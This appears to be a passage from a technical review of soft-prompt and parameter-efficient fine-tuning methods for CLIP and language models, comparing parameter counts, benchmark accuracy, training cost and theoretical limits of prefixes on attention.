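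The Adam optimizer divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradients. Mrabah and colleagues found that training on a handful of images makes this estimate too low, so the updates are much too large. In three one-image experiments, Adam's first step was 82 to 213 times as large as SGD's, relative to the size of the weights. When they scaled Adam's learning rate so that its first step matched SGD's, its average accuracy on six datasets rose from 14.5 to 76.0 percent, slightly above SGD's 74.9 percent.

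This is strong evidence against the claim that CLIP has to stay frozen when data is scarce. Mrabah and colleagues ran each method with one fixed configuration, so tuning those configurations might narrow the gap, but Adam's recovery is hard to explain if the number of trained parameters was the problem. Prompts still save storage, since a fully fine-tuned CLIP requires storing about 150 million numbers per task and a CoOp prompt requires 8,192.

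### Prompts that depend on the image

A CoOp prompt is the same for every image. In their 2022 paper, Zhou and colleagues argue that this ties it too closely to the classes in the training data. Their alternative, CoCoOp (Conditional Context Optimization), adds a small network called the Meta-Net. The Meta-Net takes the image vector $f$ and computes an offset $\pi$, which CoCoOp adds to every context vector:

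$$v_m(x) = v_m + \pi, \qquad \pi = h_\theta(f)$$

Training updates both the context vectors and the Meta-Net's parameters $\theta$. CoCoOp's main benefit is better accuracy on classes outside the training data, but it usually does worse than CoOp on the training classes. Ghiasvand and colleagues give averages of 75.4 percent for CoCoOp and 80.0 percent for CoOp with 16 images per class.

The Meta-Net shrinks the image vector from 512 numbers to 32 and then expands it back to 512, which takes 32,768 weights. Four context vectors bring the total to 34,816 parameters, or 35,360 counting the network's 544 offsets, which is why different papers give different figures. Either total is about 0.02 percent of CLIP's parameters. To check whether the extra parameters explained the benefit, Zhou and colleagues trained a CoOp prompt with 60 vectors, which has nearly as many parameters. It did slightly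 worse than a CoOp prompt with four vectors.

CoCoOp requires much more computation than CoOp. CoOp can run the class prompts through the text encoder once and reuse the resulting vectors for every image. CoCoOp produces new prompts for each image, so 100 images and 1,000 classes require 100,000 passes through the text encoder. *MaPLe* (Khattak, Rasheed and colleagues, 2022) reports that, in batches of 100, CoOp processed 1,353 images per second and CoCoOp processed 15.

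### Trained vectors in the image encoder

CoOp and CoCoOp change only the text side, so CLIP's vector for an image stays the same. If the image encoder is a transformer, it can take trained vectors too, a method Jia, Tang and colleagues developed in *Visual Prompt Tuning* (2022). A vision transformer embeds each patch of the image as a vector and adds one more, the class token, whose final value represents the whole image. Visual prompt tuning places trained vectors alongside the patch vectors and the class token.

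The shallow version inserts the vectors once, before the first layer, and the later layers process them like any other position. The deep version inserts new vectors at every layer:

$$[x_i, \_, E_i] = L_i([x_{i-1}, P_{i-1}, E_{i-1}])$$

Here $L_i$ is a frozen layer, $x$ is the class token, $E$ holds the patch vectors and $P_{i-1}$ holds the trained vectors for that layer. The blank marks the layer's outputs at the prompt positions, which the model discards because the next layer gets its own trained vectors. Prefix tuning also adds trained vectors at every layer, but it trains the keys and values directly. In deep visual prompt tuning, the frozen layer computes the keys and values from $P_{i-1}$, so each position needs half as many parameters for the same width.

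With 50 vectors of width 768, the shallow version has 38,400 parameters. The deep version has 12 times as many, 460,800, because the model has 12 layers. The shallow and deep versions are 0.04 and 0.53 percent of the size of the vision transformer that Jia and colleagues used, which has 86 million parameters. That model had no text encoder, so each task also needed a trained classification head, which for 100 classes has about 77,000 parameters, twice as many as the shallow prompt.

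Jia and colleagues compared the method with full fine-tuning on 24 classification tasks, 19 of which had 1,000 training images each. The deep version was more accurate on 20 of the 24. The largest difference was on tasks that involve geometry, such as counting objects, where the deep version averaged 55.0 percent accuracy, compared with 47.6 percent for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning was slightly better on average for medical, satellite and other specialized images. The shallow version beat full fine-tuning on only nine tasks, so most of the benefit seems to depend on placing vectors in every layer.

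### Prompts in both encoders

CLIP's prediction depends on the similarity between an image vector and a text vector, so it can help to adapt both. Independent vision-language prompting trains one set of prompt vectors in the text encoder and another in the image encoder, usually in several layers of each. The two sets are trained on the same loss but have no direct connection.

Khattak and colleagues thought that the two sets would work better if they were linked. Their method, MaPLe (Multi-modal Prompt Learning), trains two text vectors in each of the first nine layers and computes the image vectors from them. At layer $k$, a linear function $F_k$ converts each text vector of width 512 into an image vector of width 768:

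$$\tilde{P}_k = F_k(P_k)$$

The gradient from the image encoder therefore also reaches the text vectors. On the classes used for training, with 16 images each, the link made little difference. Averaged over the 11 datasets, deep prompts reached 80.2 percent in the image encoder alone and 81.7 percent in the text encoder alone. Independent prompts in both reached 82.2 percent, and MaPLe reached 82.3 percent. Khattak and colleagues argue for the link mainly because it improves results more on classes outside the training data.

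The link accounts for nearly all of MaPLe's parameters. Each $F_k$ has 393,984, so the nine of them have about 3.55 million, while the text vectors have only 9,216. Khattak and colleagues give the total as 2.85 percent of CLIP. Their percentages imply that CLIP has about 125 million parameters. If CLIP has 150 million, the share is 2.4 percent. Either way, MaPLe trains far more than 0.1 percent of the model's parameters, although its independent counterpart trains only 31,488, about 0.02 percent.

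MaPLe requires much less storage after training. The functions $F_k$ don't depend on the image, so an engineer could compute the image vectors once and discard the functions, as Li and Liang did with the network that produced their prefixes. That would leave 23,040 numbers to store.

Even without linking functions, long prompts in both encoders can exceed 0.1 percent of the model's parameters. One vector in each encoder adds 1,280 parameters per layer. With prompts in nine layers of a 150-million-parameter CLIP, 13 vectors per layer in each encoder stay just under 0.1 percent, and 14 exceed it.

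### Low-rank prompts in both encoders

MMLoP, the 2026 method by Ghiasvand and colleagues, keeps deep prompts in both encoders but trains far fewer parameters than MaPLe. It applies the idea behind LoRA to the prompts themselves, writing the prompt matrix at each layer as a product of two small matrices:

$$P_v = UV_v, \qquad P_t = UV_t$$

$P_v$ holds four image vectors and $P_t$ holds four text vectors. At the default rank of 1, $U$ is a column of four numbers, and $V_v$ and $V_t$ are single rows of width 768 and 512. The four vectors in each encoder are therefore scaled copies of one vector. Both encoders share $U$, so they are linked by the same four scaling factors, which add very few parameters.

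Each layer needs $4 + 768 + 512 = 1{,}284$ parameters, so nine layers need 11,556. The table compares this count with those of the other methods, assuming CLIP has 150 million parameters in total.

| Method | Trained parameters | Share of CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| CoOp, 4 vectors | 2,048 | 0.001% |
| CoOp, 16 vectors | 8,192 | 0.005% |
| MMLoP | 11,556 | 0.008% |
| Independent prompts in both encoders | 31,488 | 0.02% |
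| CoCoOp | 35,360 | 0.02% |
| MaPLe | 3.55 million | 2.4% |
| CoOp, separate context for each of 1,000 classes | 8.2 million | 5.5% |

Ghiasvand and colleagues emphasize that MMLoP has over 300 times fewer parameters than MaPLe. Most of that reduction comes from dropping MaPLe's linking functions. Ordinary prompts of the same length and depth would have 46,080 parameters, so the low-rank form reduces the count by a factor of four.

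In their comparison, MMLoP averages 77.5 percent with four images per class and 81.5 percent with 16, while CoOp averages 74.0 and 80.0 percent. MMLoP also improves on zero-shot CLIP for Food101, where CoOp did worse. The low rank doesn't seem to be the reason for these gains, since it lowered accuracy on the training classes from 84.2 to 83.7 percent in a separate test on half the classes of each dataset. MMLoP also has a loss term that keeps its outputs close to those of zero-shot CLIP with 60 handwritten templates, so it benefits from human wording that CoOp doesn't use. A version of LoRA for CLIP, with 184,000 parameters, roughly matched MMLoP at four images per class (77.4 percent) and beat it at 16 (83.0 percent).

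MMLoP also doesn't train faster or use less memory than MaPLe, even though it trains fewer parameters. Training took 20.3 milliseconds per image and 2.33 gigabytes of memory, compared with 19.8 milliseconds and 2.27 gigabytes for MaPLe. As in language models, most of the time and memory goes to running the frozen model and backpropagating through it.

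## Can under 0.1 percent of the parameters and little data adapt a language model?

Prompt tuning can come close to full fine-tuning by training a soft prompt with far less than 0.1 percent as many parameters as the model. The best evidence comes from an 11-billion-parameter T5 model, with prompts trained on whole datasets. The gap is larger for smaller models, and a recent comparison on Llama 3 found a very large one. With only a few dozen examples, soft prompts usually do much worse than full fine-tuning unless they start from good values, which generally come from training on a lot of other data.

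### The gap at different model sizes

Lester and colleagues compared prompt tuning with full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, using five sizes of T5. Prompt tuning scored lower on the small models, but the gap shrank as the models grew, and at 11 billion parameters the two methods matched. At that size, prompt tuning also matched a stronger form of fine-tuning, which trained one model on all eight tasks together. The comparison seems fair, since the researchers used 40 trial runs to choose settings for prompt tuning and 37 for fine-tuning.

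With a soft prompt, the 770-million-parameter T5 beat GPT-3, which is over 220 times larger but had only a text prompt with a few examples. However, the soft prompt was trained on the full training sets, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

Lester and colleagues show their scores for each model size only in a graph. *XPROMPT* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for seven of the eight SuperGLUE tasks, using prompts of 20 vectors. Its fine-tuning scores come from another paper, so small differences may reflect different settings.

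| T5 size | Full fine-tuning | Prompt tuning | Gap | Prompt as share of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million | 84.7 | 78.1 | 6.6 | 0.003% |
| 3 billion | 89.6 | 86.4 | 3.2 | 0.001% |
| 11 billion | 92.0 | 90.8 | 1.2 | 0.0007% |

The gap is even wider for smaller models. For the T5 model with 220 million parameters, Razdaibiedina and colleagues list average SuperGLUE scores of 76.2 for fine-tuning, 70.5 for their own residual method and 63.1 for prompt tuning. On five SuperGLUE tasks with the same model, adapters (small trained layers inserted between the frozen ones) scored 75.7, fine-tuning 73.9 and prompt tuning 57.8. The adapters had 1.9 million parameters, about 0.9 percent of the model's size. A small model can therefore do well with most of its weights frozen, but in this comparison that required training more parameters than 0.1 percent of the model's size.

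In *PPT*, Gu, Han and colleagues (2021) independently tested the 11-billion-parameter T5 on seven English datasets, using all the training data. Prompt tuning averaged 84.9 and fine-tuning 85.8. Together with Ma and colleagues' results, this suggests that a soft prompt for the largest T5 scores within about a point of full fine-tuning.

Ma and colleagues also looked at how much of a prompt is necessary. After training 20 vectors, they multiplied each vector $p_i$ by a mask $\gamma_i$, initially set to 1, and measured how sensitive the loss $\mathcal{L}$ was to that mask, averaged over the training examples $x$:

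$$I_{p_i} = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \gamma_i}\right|$$

Ma and colleagues deleted the vectors with the lowest scores, split each remaining vector into 16 pieces, and deleted the least important pieces in the same way. They then reset the remaining numbers to their values from before the pruning and trained them again. On RTE, a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the pruned prompt for the 3-billion-parameter model kept only 512 of its 40,960 numbers, and its accuracy rose from 89.2 to 92.8 percent. Some of the gain may be luck, because it amounts to ten more correct answers on RTE's 277 validation examples and they tried nine pruning fractions. The result is still good evidence that 512 numbers can be enough for a simple task.

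### The 0.1 percent claim for prefix tuning

Li and Liang reported that prefix tuning could match full fine-tuning with 0.1 percent of the parameters, not counting a network they discarded after training.

Prefix tuning got its best results with GPT-2 on describing tables in words. Quality was measured with BLEU, which scores how many short word sequences a text shares with human-written references. On a dataset of restaurant descriptions, prefix tuning scored 69.7 and fine-tuning 68.2. On the most varied dataset, prefix tuning scored 46.4 and fine-tuning 46.2. On a third dataset, WebNLG, prefix tuning led by 8.6 points, but this lead came entirely from topics absent from the training data. Fine-tuning did slightly better on familiar topics.

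Summarizing news articles was harder. Li and Liang tested BART, a model with an encoder and a decoder, and measured overlap with human summaries with ROUGE-L. A prefix with 0.1 percent of the parameters scored 35.1, one with 2 percent scored 36.1, and full fine-tuning scored 37.3. Using 20 times as many parameters closed less than half of the gap with full fine-tuning. Li and Liang suggest several possible reasons for the gap, including that the articles were 17 times as long as the tables and that the model had to work out which points were important.

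### Why did soft prompts do so badly on Llama 3?

*PEFT-Bench* (Belanec, Pecher and colleagues, 2025) tested seven PEFT methods on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, trained to follow instructions. Across 27 datasets covering language understanding, mathematics and programming, prompt tuning averaged 50.0 and LoRA averaged 80.1. That gap is much larger than the few points the T5 results might lead one to expect for a model of this size.

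The next table gives plain averages of their scores on the 27 datasets. These averages differ by up to four points from those in the paper. Among the methods in the table, LNTuning trains the numbers that rescale vectors between the model's main operations. BitFit trains only offsets, which Belanec and colleagues had to add because Llama 3 has none in the relevant places. IA3 trains vectors that multiply some of the model's internal values.

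| Method | Trained parameters | Share of model | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 14.7 million | 0.18% | 77.9 |
| LNTuning | 266,240 | 0.003% | 75.6 |
| BitFit | 163,840 | 0.002% | 74.9 |
| IA3 | 196,608 | 0.002% | 74.7 |
| No training | 0 | 0% | 56.6 |
| P-Tuning | 53.1 million | 0.66% | 54.7 |
| Prompt tuning | 409,600 | 0.005% | 50.2 |
| Prefix tuning | 34.2 million | 0.43% | 41.9 |

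Three methods trained fewer parameters than prompt tuning and scored about 25 points higher. Training well under 0.1 percent of the parameters was therefore enough to improve Llama 3 substantially, so prompt tuning can't have failed just because it trained so few. P-Tuning and prefix tuning trained far more parameters than LoRA, counting the networks that produce their vectors, and still did worse than the model without any further training.

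Part of the gap comes from the scoring. Belanec and colleagues scored most of the classification tasks with F1, which combines how many of the model's "yes" answers are correct with how many of the true "yes" cases it finds. A model that answers "no" to every question in a balanced yes/no test has an accuracy of 50 percent but an F1 of zero. Some of the soft prompts made the model give the same answer every time. Prompt tuning scored 0.0 on WinoGrande, a common-sense test with two possible answers, where LoRA scored 88.2. The gaps on such datasets would probably be smaller if measured by accuracy.

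Prompt tuning also seems to have learned very little from its training data. On 11 of the 27 datasets, it scored within two points of the untrained model. On MNLI, which has about 390,000 training examples, it scored 59.9, compared with 59.2 for the untrained model and 91.1 for LoRA. Training made ten passes through that data in batches of four, or nearly 900,000 steps, so the low score is unlikely to be due to too few examples or steps.

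The learning rate is a more likely cause. Belanec and colleagues used 0.00005 for every method, whereas Lester and colleagues used a rate 6,000 times higher for prompt tuning. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the models and optimisers differ. If the rate was too low for Llama 3, the prompts would have stayed close to their starting values, the embeddings of 100 randomly chosen tokens. Each question would then, in effect, have followed 100 random words, which could explain why the model often did worse than with no prompt.

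A low learning rate explains the prefix tuning results less well. Li and Liang's default rate was also 0.00005, and it worked on GPT-2, although they adjusted their settings for each task. The prefix also lowered Llama 3's score on COPA, a test of cause and effect, from 73.8 to 7.5, so it changed the model's behavior substantially. Ma and colleagues had trouble with prefix tuning too. On the 770-million-parameter T5, it averaged 64.5, compared with 78.1 for prompt tuning, and training failed completely on one of the seven tasks.

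Better settings would probably narrow the gap. Belanec and colleagues say soft prompts would probably need their settings tuned separately for each dataset, and results from T5 support this. When Razdaibiedina and colleagues varied the learning rate for plain prompt tuning, one task did best with low rates, another with high rates, and a third only at one particular rate. PEFT-Bench can't show how much of the gap would remain, because it includes only one configuration of each method.

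Llama 3 also differs from T5 in ways that tuning can't change. T5's encoder lets the prompt's positions attend to the input, whereas in Llama 3 the positions at the front can't attend to anything after them. None of these experiments tests whether this matters. Theory also limits what a soft prompt can make a frozen model do. Even without those limits, LoRA's success with the same default settings is a practical advantage, since few users want to run dozens of trials for every task.

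### Training on a few dozen examples

Gu and colleagues tested the largest T5 with only 32 labelled examples for training and another 32 for choosing settings. The table gives average scores over five runs. "With text" means that the researchers also put each input into a handwritten template, such as adding "It was" and a blank after a film review. "Pre-trained" is their own method, which trains the prompt on other text first.

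| Task | Full fine-tuning | Prompt tuning | Prompt tuning with text | Pre-trained prompt | Pre-trained prompt with text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 labels (SST-2) | 91.4 | 70.5 | 87.6 | 93.5 | 93.8 |
| Film reviews, 5 labels (SST-5) | 40.6 | 32.3 | 40.9 | 50.2 | 50.1 |
| Middle-school reading exams | 62.9 | 34.7 | 53.5 | 60.0 | 62.5 |
| High-school reading exams | 54.8 | 31.6 | 44.2 | 53.0 | 52.2 |
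| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 80.8 | 61.0 | 79.8 | 66.4 | 82.0 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) | 64.1 | 53.5 | 56.8 | 58.9 | 59.8 |
| The same, 3 labels (CB) | 86.5 | 50.7 | 66.5 | 71.2 | 73.2 |
| Average | 68.7 | 47.8 | 61.3 | 64.7 | 67.7 |

With 32 examples, plain prompt tuning averaged 21 points below full fine-tuning, though the two nearly matched on the same tasks and model with all the data. On the yes/no questions, it scored no better than always answering "yes", which would be right about 62 percent of the time. The handwritten text made a large difference, so a learned prompt did not replace human wording with so few examples.

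To pre-train prompts, Gu and colleagues used 10 gigabytes of ordinary text to build tasks resembling their target tasks. For sentence-pair tasks, they trained the prompt to help the frozen model classify two sentences as neighbours, from different parts of one document, or from different documents. For sentiment tasks, a smaller model trained on labelled Yelp reviews labelled the text. The researchers then used the pre-trained prompts as starting values for the 32-example tasks.

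They write that their method beats full fine-tuning on most of the English datasets, but this holds only if one picks the best of their three versions for each dataset. The basic version does so only on the two film-review tasks. With another 11-billion-parameter model, the basic version beat full fine-tuning on all seven Chinese datasets. The labelled Yelp reviews don't seem essential, because a version that used only unlabelled text reached 94.4 percent on the two-label film reviews.

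Ma and colleagues also trained on 32 examples, using the 3-billion-parameter T5. Prompt tuning answered 69.8 percent of the yes/no questions and 66.1 percent of the RTE examples correctly, and their pruned prompts added less than two points to each score. These scores are higher than those Gu and colleagues got from a larger model, but they may be inflated. Ma and colleagues used a single sample of 32 examples and appear to have chosen the best version of each prompt on the same validation data that produced the final scores. For the yes/no questions, that data has 3,270 labelled examples, about a hundred times as many as the training set.

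Razdaibiedina and colleagues tested prompt tuning on the 770-million-parameter T5 with 5, 20 and 100 examples per class. Their residual method raised the average SuperGLUE score over plain prompt tuning by 7 points with 5 examples per class and by 2 points with 20. This suggests that plain prompt tuning does poorly on small datasets partly because the prompts are hard to train, and that this weakness could be reduced without extra data.

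*Few-shot Unified Question Answering* (Bansal, Yavuz and colleagues, 2023) covers a wider range of sample sizes, using the 220-million-parameter T5 on 16 question-answering datasets. Some prompts started from random words, while others, labeled "transferred" in the table, started from the average of three prompts already trained on similar question-answering tasks.

| Training examples per dataset | Full fine-tuning | Prompt from random words | Transferred prompt |
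|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 45.1 | 38.9 | 45.6 |
| 32 | 46.4 | 42.8 | 46.9 |
| 128 | 50.1 | 44.4 | 50.8 |
| 256 | 53.0 | 45.8 | 52.3 |
| 1,024 | 59.7 | 46.7 | 57.3 |
| All | 70.6 | 65.0 | 66.0 |

A transferred prompt did as well as full fine-tuning with up to 128 examples, but fine-tuning did better with more. Prompts that started from random words hardly improved between 256 and 1,024 examples, although they gained 18 points when Bansal and colleagues used all the data. Slow learning therefore seems to be as much of a problem for these prompts as overfitting.

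When Bansal and colleagues moved to the larger 770-million-parameter T5 with 1,024 examples, the gap between fine-tuning and transferred prompts grew from about 3 points to about 12, contrary to what the SuperGLUE results might suggest. They ran the larger model with only one random seed, but a change of 9 points, averaged over 16 datasets, is probably too large to be chance.

On small datasets, prefix tuning beat full fine-tuning by an average of 2.9 BLEU points at describing tables, and its lead narrowed as the data grew. Li and Liang trained on 50, 100, 200 and 500 examples, using five samples of each size, two random seeds and small validation sets. These results don't contradict the poor results for input-layer prompts on classification, because prefix tuning adds vectors at every layer and the tasks involved writing text. For images, CoOp needed about two examples per class to clearly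 beat handwritten prompts.

### Why initialization matters most with little data

A prompt of 100 vectors in the largest T5 has 409,600 numbers, which is 12,800 for each of 32 training examples. Many combinations of those numbers would label all 32 examples correctly, and the examples alone aren't enough to tell which would also work on new text. Gradient descent tends to find a solution near its starting point, so the result depends heavily on that starting point. With thousands of examples, far fewer combinations fit the data, and training is more likely to reach a good prompt from any reasonable start.

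Full fine-tuning adjusts 11 billion parameters and still does better than prompt tuning with 32 examples, so having too many parameters for the data can't fully explain prompt tuning's weaker results. A likely reason is that fine-tuning starts from the pretrained model unchanged, whereas prompt tuning starts by putting 100 unfamiliar vectors in front of every input. The first stage of training may only undo the harm these vectors cause.

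The variation between runs fits this account. On the two-label film reviews, plain prompt tuning had a standard deviation of 15.5 points across Gu and colleagues' five runs, so some runs did well while others were close to guessing. Pre-training the prompt reduced the standard deviation to 0.3 points.

Starting a soft prompt from the embeddings of real words doesn't always help. Gu and colleagues tried the labels, random vocabulary words, and words from the task's own data. On film reviews, these scored between 57.0 and 58.9 percent, while starting from random numbers scored 70.5 percent. On the yes/no questions, only the labels helped, and only by 2 points. Lester and colleagues got better results with label words, but they used smaller models and full datasets.

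For the largest T5, a good starting prompt seems to require prior training on other datasets, so "little data" describes only the new task. A user who downloads a trained prompt may need only 16 examples of that task, but the transferred prompts in Bansal and colleagues' study came from 16 source datasets with about 1.6 million training examples in total. The source tasks also have to be relevant. Transferred prompts helped much less on ShARC, a dataset about applying written rules in a conversation, which had little in common with the source datasets.

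### Training time, memory and longer inputs

Training fewer parameters does not necessarily take less time. Gu and colleagues found that each step of prompt tuning was faster than a step of full fine-tuning, but prompt tuning needed so many more steps that it took longer overall. Pre-training the prompt sped up prompt tuning considerably, though full fine-tuning still converged a little faster. Prefix tuning may be faster than full fine-tuning for some tasks. Li and Liang report that one pass through 22,000 examples took 0.2 hours with prefix tuning and 0.3 hours with full fine-tuning.

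Prompt length also affects training time. On the yes/no questions, Lester and colleagues' largest model converged in 21 minutes with one vector, 53 minutes with 20, and almost four hours with 100. Reducing the parameter count can also add work. To get their smallest prompts, Ma and colleagues trained a full prompt, pruned it by different amounts, and retrained what was left each time.

Backpropagation through the frozen model requires storing intermediate results for every position in the input, including the prompt's. This can take up more memory than a small set of trained weights does. Belanec and colleagues express the cost of each method as a factor between 0 and 1, where $M$ is the amount used and $C$ is a fixed reference amount:

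$$\text{factor} = \frac{1}{1 + M/C}$$

For memory during training, $C$ is 94 gigabytes. Prompt tuning's factor of 0.69 gives $M = 94 \times (1/0.69 - 1)$, or about 42 gigabytes. LoRA's factor of 0.77 gives about 28 gigabytes, even though LoRA trained 36 times as many parameters. These figures are averages of each run's peak memory use. Belanec and colleagues saw unexplained spikes early in prompt tuning, so another implementation might use less memory.

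The same formula gives the number of arithmetic operations needed to run the finished model, with $C$ now 10 trillion, roughly twice what Llama 3 needs for an average input in the benchmark. Prompt tuning's factor of 0.86 means about 1.6 trillion extra operations, which increases the computation for an average input by roughly a third. LoRA adds almost nothing. Prompt tuning adds these operations to every request, whereas training happens only once, so for a busy service the 100 extra positions could matter much more than the size of the file.

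A soft prompt adds proportionally less computation when the input is longer or the prompt is shorter. Razdaibiedina and colleagues tested the 770-million-parameter T5 on four SuperGLUE tasks and found that plain prompt tuning averaged 81.2 with two vectors, 83.0 with 10, and 83.6 with 100. On tasks like these, cutting the prompt from 100 vectors to 10 would remove most of the extra computation and lower the average score by less than a point.

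### How many people use soft prompts?

Most people who publish adapted models use LoRA. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, a study of safety and fairness, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) counted the methods used on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, while choosing which ones to include. They found 49,982 models with a readable configuration file for a PEFT method.

| Method | Models on Hugging Face | Share |
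|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 48,007 | 96.0% |
| Prompt tuning | 640 | 1.3% |
| Prefix tuning | 608 | 1.2% |
| P-Tuning | 448 | 0.9% |
| IA3 | 100 | 0.2% |

Public uploads included 75 LoRA models for every prompt-tuned one. These counts leave out models that companies use privately, and an uploaded model may have no users. They are also a poor guide to quality, since IA3 scored about 25 points higher than prompt tuning on Llama 3 but had less than a sixth as many uploads.

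Storage gives users little reason to choose a soft prompt over LoRA. At four bytes per parameter, the prompt that Belanec and colleagues trained for Llama 3 takes up 1.6 megabytes, and their LoRA matrices take up 59. Both are tiny next to the model, which is 32 gigabytes at the same precision. Software support can also limit the choice of method. Taraghi and colleagues left out prefix tuning because Hugging Face's PEFT library didn't support it for some of their models.

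Soft prompts are still useful where many small, separate adaptations are helpful. Razdaibiedina and colleagues mention continual learning, in which prompts are trained in sequence as a model takes on new tasks, but they warn that needing 100 or more vectors for stable results is a serious limitation there. Researchers are also still developing soft prompts for classifying images from a few examples, as Ghiasvand and colleagues did with MMLoP in 2026.

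## What can a soft prompt not make a frozen model do?

A soft prompt can't directly change how an attention layer divides its attention among the input tokens. It can only take some attention away from all of them and add its own contribution. Soft prompts are therefore good at bringing out abilities a model already has, and probably poor at adding new ones. The clearest evidence comes from single layers and very small models, so it is uncertain how much these limits matter for large models.

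### How a prefix changes one attention layer

Prefix tuning is the easiest case to analyse, because the keys and values at the prefix positions are the same for every input. In the earlier example, "the plot was not dull", the position of "dull" gave "not" a weight of 0.6 and itself a weight of 0.4. Softmax computes these weights by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose the exponentials are 6 for "not" and 4 for "dull". Adding a prefix with an exponential of 10 raises the sum from 10 to 20, so the weights become 0.3 for "not", 0.2 for "dull" and 0.5 for the prefix. "Not" still gets 1.5 times as much attention as "dull".

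In general, let $A_{ij}$ be the weight that position $i$ gives to input token $j$ without a prefix, and let $a_i$ be the share of its attention that goes to the prefix. The new weight is

$$A'_{ij} = (1-a_i)\,A_{ij}$$

The layer's output at position $i$ is the weighted sum of the values, so the old output $o_i$ becomes

$$o'_i = (1-a_i)\,o_i + \sum_k a_{ik}v_k$$

where $v_k$ is the value vector at prefix position $k$ and $a_{ik}$ is that position's part of $a_i$. If the values are (1, 0) for "not" and (0, 1) for "dull", the old output is (0.6, 0.4). A prefix with the value (2, −1) and half the attention changes it to (1.3, −0.3).

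Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) used this derivation in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* to argue that prefix tuning is less powerful than full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can change the query and key matrices, and therefore the ratio of 0.6 to 0.4. They also checked the result on the first layer of Meta's LLaMA, where a prefix left the relative attention among the input tokens unchanged.

A prefix with one position always adds a vector in the same direction, and the input affects only its size. A longer prefix can add different mixtures of its value vectors for different inputs, but Petrov and colleagues found that attention was spread over the prefix positions in nearly the same way for every input, so the mixture barely changed. They suggest that each prefix vector has to meet two conflicting requirements, attracting attention through the key matrix and setting the direction through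 the value matrix. Li and Liang's version trains the keys and values separately, so it shouldn't have this conflict.

In models that generate text from left to right, like Llama and GPT, prompt tuning is a special case of prefix tuning. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves this layer by layer. The prompt positions never receive information from the input that follows them, so their keys and values are the same for every input, like those of a prefix.

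The proof fails for models such as T5, where the prompt positions receive information from the input. From the second layer on, these positions' contribution can vary with the input in more complex ways, which might help explain why prompt tuning did better on T5 than on Llama 3.

### Existing skills and new ones

Petrov and colleagues tested the limit on very small transformers. They trained a single-layer model to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did correctly 91 percent of the time. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85 percent accuracy. With a one-position prefix instead of fine-tuning, its accuracy on descending order was 0 percent. The pretrained model attended to the smallest digits first, and it still did so with the prefix.

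Another single-layer model learned four tasks in pretraining: sorting in ascending or descending order, and adding one or two to each digit. Nothing in the input indicated which task to do, so it got each one right about a quarter of the time. A prefix of one position raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90 and 98 percent. The model already had the attention patterns for all four tasks, and the prefix only had to select one.

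Prefixes could also combine skills. With a 12-position prefix, a 40-layer model pretrained on the same four tasks learned to sort the digits and then add one to each with 93 percent accuracy. However, it got only 1 percent right on a "double histogram" task, which replaces each digit with the number of times it occurs, so that 3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1. In a 4-layer model, a 12-position prefix scored 0 percent on this task, while LoRA scored 92 percent with the same number of trained parameters, so parameter count can't explain the failure.

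Petrov and colleagues see a possible safety benefit, since a prompt may be unable to teach a model harmful skills it lacks. By the same reasoning, when an attacker's prompt does produce harmful behavior, the model probably already had the skill and its safety training had only hidden it. They acknowledge that they mostly studied toy problems. A large language model has learned so many skills that it is hard to know which tasks are new to it.

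### What later layers can do

A prefix changes the output of one layer, which is the input to the next, so it can change the next layer's attention pattern indirectly. Petrov and colleagues worked this out for two attention layers with nothing in between. Let $\mu$ be the value vector of a one-position prefix, and let $H$ be the product of the second layer's query and key matrices. Leaving out a constant factor, the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ in the second layer is

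$$a_ia_j\,\mu^\top H\mu + (1-a_i)a_j\,o_i^\top H\mu + a_i(1-a_j)\,\mu^\top Ho_j + (1-a_i)(1-a_j)\,o_i^\top Ho_j$$

The last term is the original score, scaled down. Each other term involves the original output of at most one of the two tokens. The prefix can therefore make a word like "not" more prominent in the second layer, but unlike full fine-tuning, it can't change $H$, which determines how pairs of tokens interact.

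Real models also have feedforward networks between their attention layers, which allow more complicated effects. In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured attention in large language models. They found that prefix tuning changed the attention patterns significantly, and that longer prefixes changed them more, but the prefixes still performed badly. They conclude that an inability to change attention patterns may explain failures in shallow transformers, but not in deep ones.

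### Transformers built to follow prompts

Several theorems appear to show that prompts have no such limits. In *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) proved that a single transformer can approximate every function in a very large class, with a different soft prompt for each. The class contains all functions whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input.

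Their proof rounds all inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite number of functions. It then builds a transformer that contains all of them and uses the prompt to select one. Even if inputs and outputs are just pairs of numbers between 0 and 1, rounded to steps of 0.1, there are 100 possible inputs and 100 possible outputs, so the transformer has to store $100^{100}$ functions.

A more economical construction comes from Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*. They showed that one attention head (a single copy of the attention mechanism, of which a layer usually has several) is enough for any continuous function of a vector of length one. The prefix serves as a table of sample points. Each position stores a point $p_k$ and the function's value there, and the head computes

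$$f(x) \approx \frac{\sum_k \exp(\lambda\, x\cdot p_k)\,f(p_k)}{\sum_k \exp(\lambda\, x\cdot p_k)}$$

A large $\lambda$ concentrates attention on the points nearest to $x$. For functions of a whole sequence of $T$ tokens, $T+2$ attention layers are enough.

This is consistent with the derivation for a single layer. The head's frozen matrices are set so that the prefix receives nearly all the attention. When $a_i = 1$, the prefix's contribution replaces the original output entirely.

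These theorems prove that some transformer exists that prompts can steer to any function, but not that prompts can do this to an already trained model. In their 2024 paper, Petrov and colleagues write that pretraining on real data is very unlikely to produce the weights their construction for sequences needs, and that the range of functions a real model can reach is still an open question. *Ask, and it shall be given* has the same limitation, since it proves that a suitable finite transformer can compute any computable function given the right prompt.

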